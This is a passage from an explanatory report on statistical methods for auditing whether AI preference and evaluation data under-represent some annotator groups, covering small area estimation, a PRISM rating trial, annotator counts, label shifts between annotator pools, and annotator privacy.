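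Bhadra and Polson (2026) explain in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* that, for a given amount of sampling error, the Fay-Herriot model pulls every group's estimate toward its prediction by the same fraction, so it can't distinguish a group that is truly unusual from one whose measurement is noisy. They propose a horseshoe prior instead, which gives each group its own scale. It pulls most groups strongly toward the prediction but leaves groups with very strong evidence almost unchanged.

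For example, if the small group's measured loss were 27 points, the Fay-Herriot estimate would be 9.7. By Bhadra and Polson's approximation, the horseshoe would lower the measured loss by only about 1.6 points. The horseshoe would help much less with the original loss of 10 points, which is less than two standard errors from the prediction.

In a test using lip cancer rates in Scottish districts, a model that smoothed each district's rate toward those of its neighbours best predicted the rates of omitted districts. The horseshoe prior was better at flagging districts with unusually high or low rates. An audit for lost preferences needs both kinds of result because its purpose is to find the exceptions.

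Outliers can also worsen the estimates for other groups. *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (2021) shows that one extreme enough area can make the standard model stop shrinking any area, so the ordinary areas lose the benefit of shrinkage. Ideally, a team would use the outlier's own data and shrink the rest, but it doesn't know in advance which group is the outlier. *A two-component normal mixture alternative to the Fay-Herriot model* (2015) addresses this by assuming that a small proportion of areas may come from a distribution with a larger variance.

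A team could also reduce the danger by adding each group's retention ratio to the regression, which would improve the prediction. The estimate for a group that lost most of its pairs would then move toward the typical result for such groups. If the prediction for the small group were 7 points instead of 2, its estimate would be 7.9. Whatever model it uses, the team should publish the unadjusted figure beside the adjusted one.

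### A trial on PRISM's ratings

Kawano and colleagues tested small area estimation on PRISM's 68,371 ratings, treating them as the records of one chatbot service. They divided the ratings into 63 cells, one for each combination of 21 models and three conversation types. They then drew a random 10 per cent of the ratings in each cell, about 108, and estimated the cell's average satisfaction. They repeated this 100 times. Because they had all the ratings, they could measure the error of every estimate.

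They also had GPT-5-nano predict all 68,371 ratings, which cost about six dollars. Its predictions correlated at 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with the cells' averages. Some methods used these predictions alone, and others added features of the conversation, such as the answer's length. The table gives typical errors in points on PRISM's 1–100 scale.

| Method | 10% of ratings | 20% of ratings |
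|---|---|---|
| Each cell's sampled ratings only | 2.51 | 1.68 |
| With predictions and conversation features | 2.15 | 1.45 |
| With predictions, plus shrinkage | 2.25 | 1.56 |
| With predictions, plus shrinkage within each model's cells | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| With predictions and conversation features, plus shrinkage | 1.53 | 1.19 |

The best method had a lower error with 10 per cent of the ratings than the plain average had with 20 per cent. In the quarter of cells with the least precise data, it also narrowed the 95 per cent intervals from an average of 15 points to 7.

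Part of this gain would not carry over to an audit of preferences, because one of the conversation features was whether the participant had chosen the answer, which is what the model has to predict in an audit. Participants gave chosen answers an average of 82 points, compared with 54 for the others. Without the conversation features, shrinkage reduced the error by 10 to 22 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the best method.

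The cells were also combinations of models and conversation types, not groups of annotators. GPT-5-nano had no information about the participants, so it might predict a minority's average much less accurately. In a second test, on AI benchmark questions, shrinking toward a common average without any predictions barely helped. Good predictions therefore matter more than shrinkage alone, and predictions from demographics are usually weak.

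Kawano and colleagues propose checking whether shrinkage helps using only the sampled data. They repeatedly fit each method to part of the sample, test it on the rest, and correct for the noise in the test portion. On PRISM, they estimated the chosen method's error at about 1.07 times its true error, while ordinary cross-validation gave four times the true error. But their score averages over all the cells and gives larger cells more weight, so a method could pass while doing badly on one small group.

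### More labels do not fix a biased choice of labels

None of this works if the test judgements come from a biased selection. The biased samples that Kawano and colleagues drew from PRISM stayed biased no matter how many ratings they contained.

Chosen answers were about half as likely as rejected ones to enter those samples. If participants chose two fifths of the answers, a biased sample would contain only about 26 per cent chosen answers. Based on the average ratings, the sample's average would then be nearly 4 points too low, which is more than twice the typical error of the best method in the table. GPT-5-nano's predictions could not have corrected this error either, because they differed by only about 5 points between chosen and rejected answers.

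A team could easily end up with an unrepresentative test set by using conversations that users had complained about or that reviewers had picked out. It should draw the test judgements at random, or record each one's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance.

### How many annotators should judge each item?

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between a model that matched human ratings and a slightly worse one. They found that five to ten ratings per item were too few to detect the difference reliably on many common measures. With 1,000 items, a comparison based on average error needed at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 ratings. For a fixed total number of ratings, fewer items with as many as 100 annotators each could work better.

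That simulation treated every rating as independent, although real annotators each judge many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real annotators from DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset in which everyone judged the same conversations. They compared a simulated model that reflected the annotators' judgements with one that had 30 per cent of its responses changed at random.

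Detecting this difference took at least 1,000 ratings using average error, with 100 annotators per conversation, and at least 5,000 using accuracy against the most common label, with 40 annotators per conversation. When only 20 per cent of responses were changed, average error needed 2,500 ratings, and accuracy did not detect the difference even with 50,000. Ignoring which annotator gave which rating made the task look easier, reducing the apparent number of annotators needed for average error from 100 per conversation to 40.

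These numbers are for a whole pool of annotators. No racial group in DICES-350 has more than 25 members once spammers are removed, so the dataset can't support a comparison that needs 40 annotators from each group. Some audits need fewer judgements per item. On a dataset of social media comments, Pandita and colleagues found that one annotator per comment was enough for accuracy, provided there were enough comments. A team can therefore use many prompts with one judgement each to estimate how well a model predicts a group's choices. But it needs many judgements of the same prompt to learn how divided the group is about that prompt.

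### Changing the annotators changes the labels

A stable average can hide large changes in individual labels. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses the MultiPref dataset, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. Among the 2,885 items where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6 per cent, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent. Yet both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models in the dataset.

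The ranking stayed the same partly because there were so few models. Jha estimates that with ten evenly spaced models, changing the pool would change at least one model's rank 86 per cent of the time, and with 20 it would almost certainly do so.

Chance could explain many of the opposite winners. If people split 82 to 18 on every item, two pools from the same population would pick opposite winners on about 9 per cent of the items where the two annotators in each pool agreed, ignoring ties. Shuffling annotators between the pools would show how much of the difference reflects expertise, but Jha doesn't report doing this. The finding therefore shows that individual labels depend heavily on who happens to give them, but not how much the two pools' tastes differ.

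Language models can't safely replace the missing annotators. All three models that Jha tested as judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), one model's scores for 1,600 summaries had an average correlation of 0.55 with three experts' ratings but only 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other crowdworkers, so they weren't answering at random. The experts had seen one another's scores before giving their final ratings, so the two panels differed in procedure as well as membership.

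### Missing records and privacy

Most teams outside the company that collected a dataset can't do this audit. Narayanan checked 13 datasets used to test AI judges and found only one that allowed two groups' ratings to be compared item by item. PRISM has only one annotator per conversation, and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify who gave each score. Once a developer has deleted annotator IDs, nobody can count how many people a cut removed, estimate ρ, or test on people whose judgements weren't used in training.

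*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details. The papers described how annotators were recruited for 90 per cent of tasks but gave their language proficiency for only 24 per cent. Papers that used annotators to evaluate models reported less than those that used them to build datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that researchers may have recorded details they didn't publish. Some teams may therefore be able to run an audit that outsiders can't.

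Commercial developers publish little more. Google's first Gemini report mentions considering age, gender presentation and ethnic diversity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives". *Decoding Alignment* notes it is unclear whether these initiatives included collecting preference data.

Demographic data covers only the groups that somebody chose to record. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed hate speech datasets and found that 78, more than half, reported no annotator demographics. Age and gender were each reported in 33 datasets, but sexual orientation in only six and political leanings in three. Without a record of sexual orientation, a team could not find out whether a filter had removed gay annotators' judgements of homophobic text, where their views might matter most. Clustering annotators by their past judgements may reveal an unrecorded group, but only if the group is large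 enough to form a cluster.

Recording more about annotators increases the risk to their privacy. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe, and say that reporting must respect privacy and consent. A random ID offers limited protection when it links many answers from the same person. In Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries, the median annotator made 67 comparisons. A few demographic details can make someone unique in a dataset, and a long record of their choices may then expose their views on religion or politics.

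A team can reduce this risk by storing attributes separately from the pairs, limiting who can link them, and publishing only totals for each group. Hiding totals for very small groups protects people further but removes those groups from the published audit. A minimum of ten people, for example, would exclude PRISM's eight Indigenous participants. The team could still check the hidden groups internally or let an outside auditor do so under a confidentiality agreement. It would need the annotators' consent to use their attributes this way, ideally before they start work.
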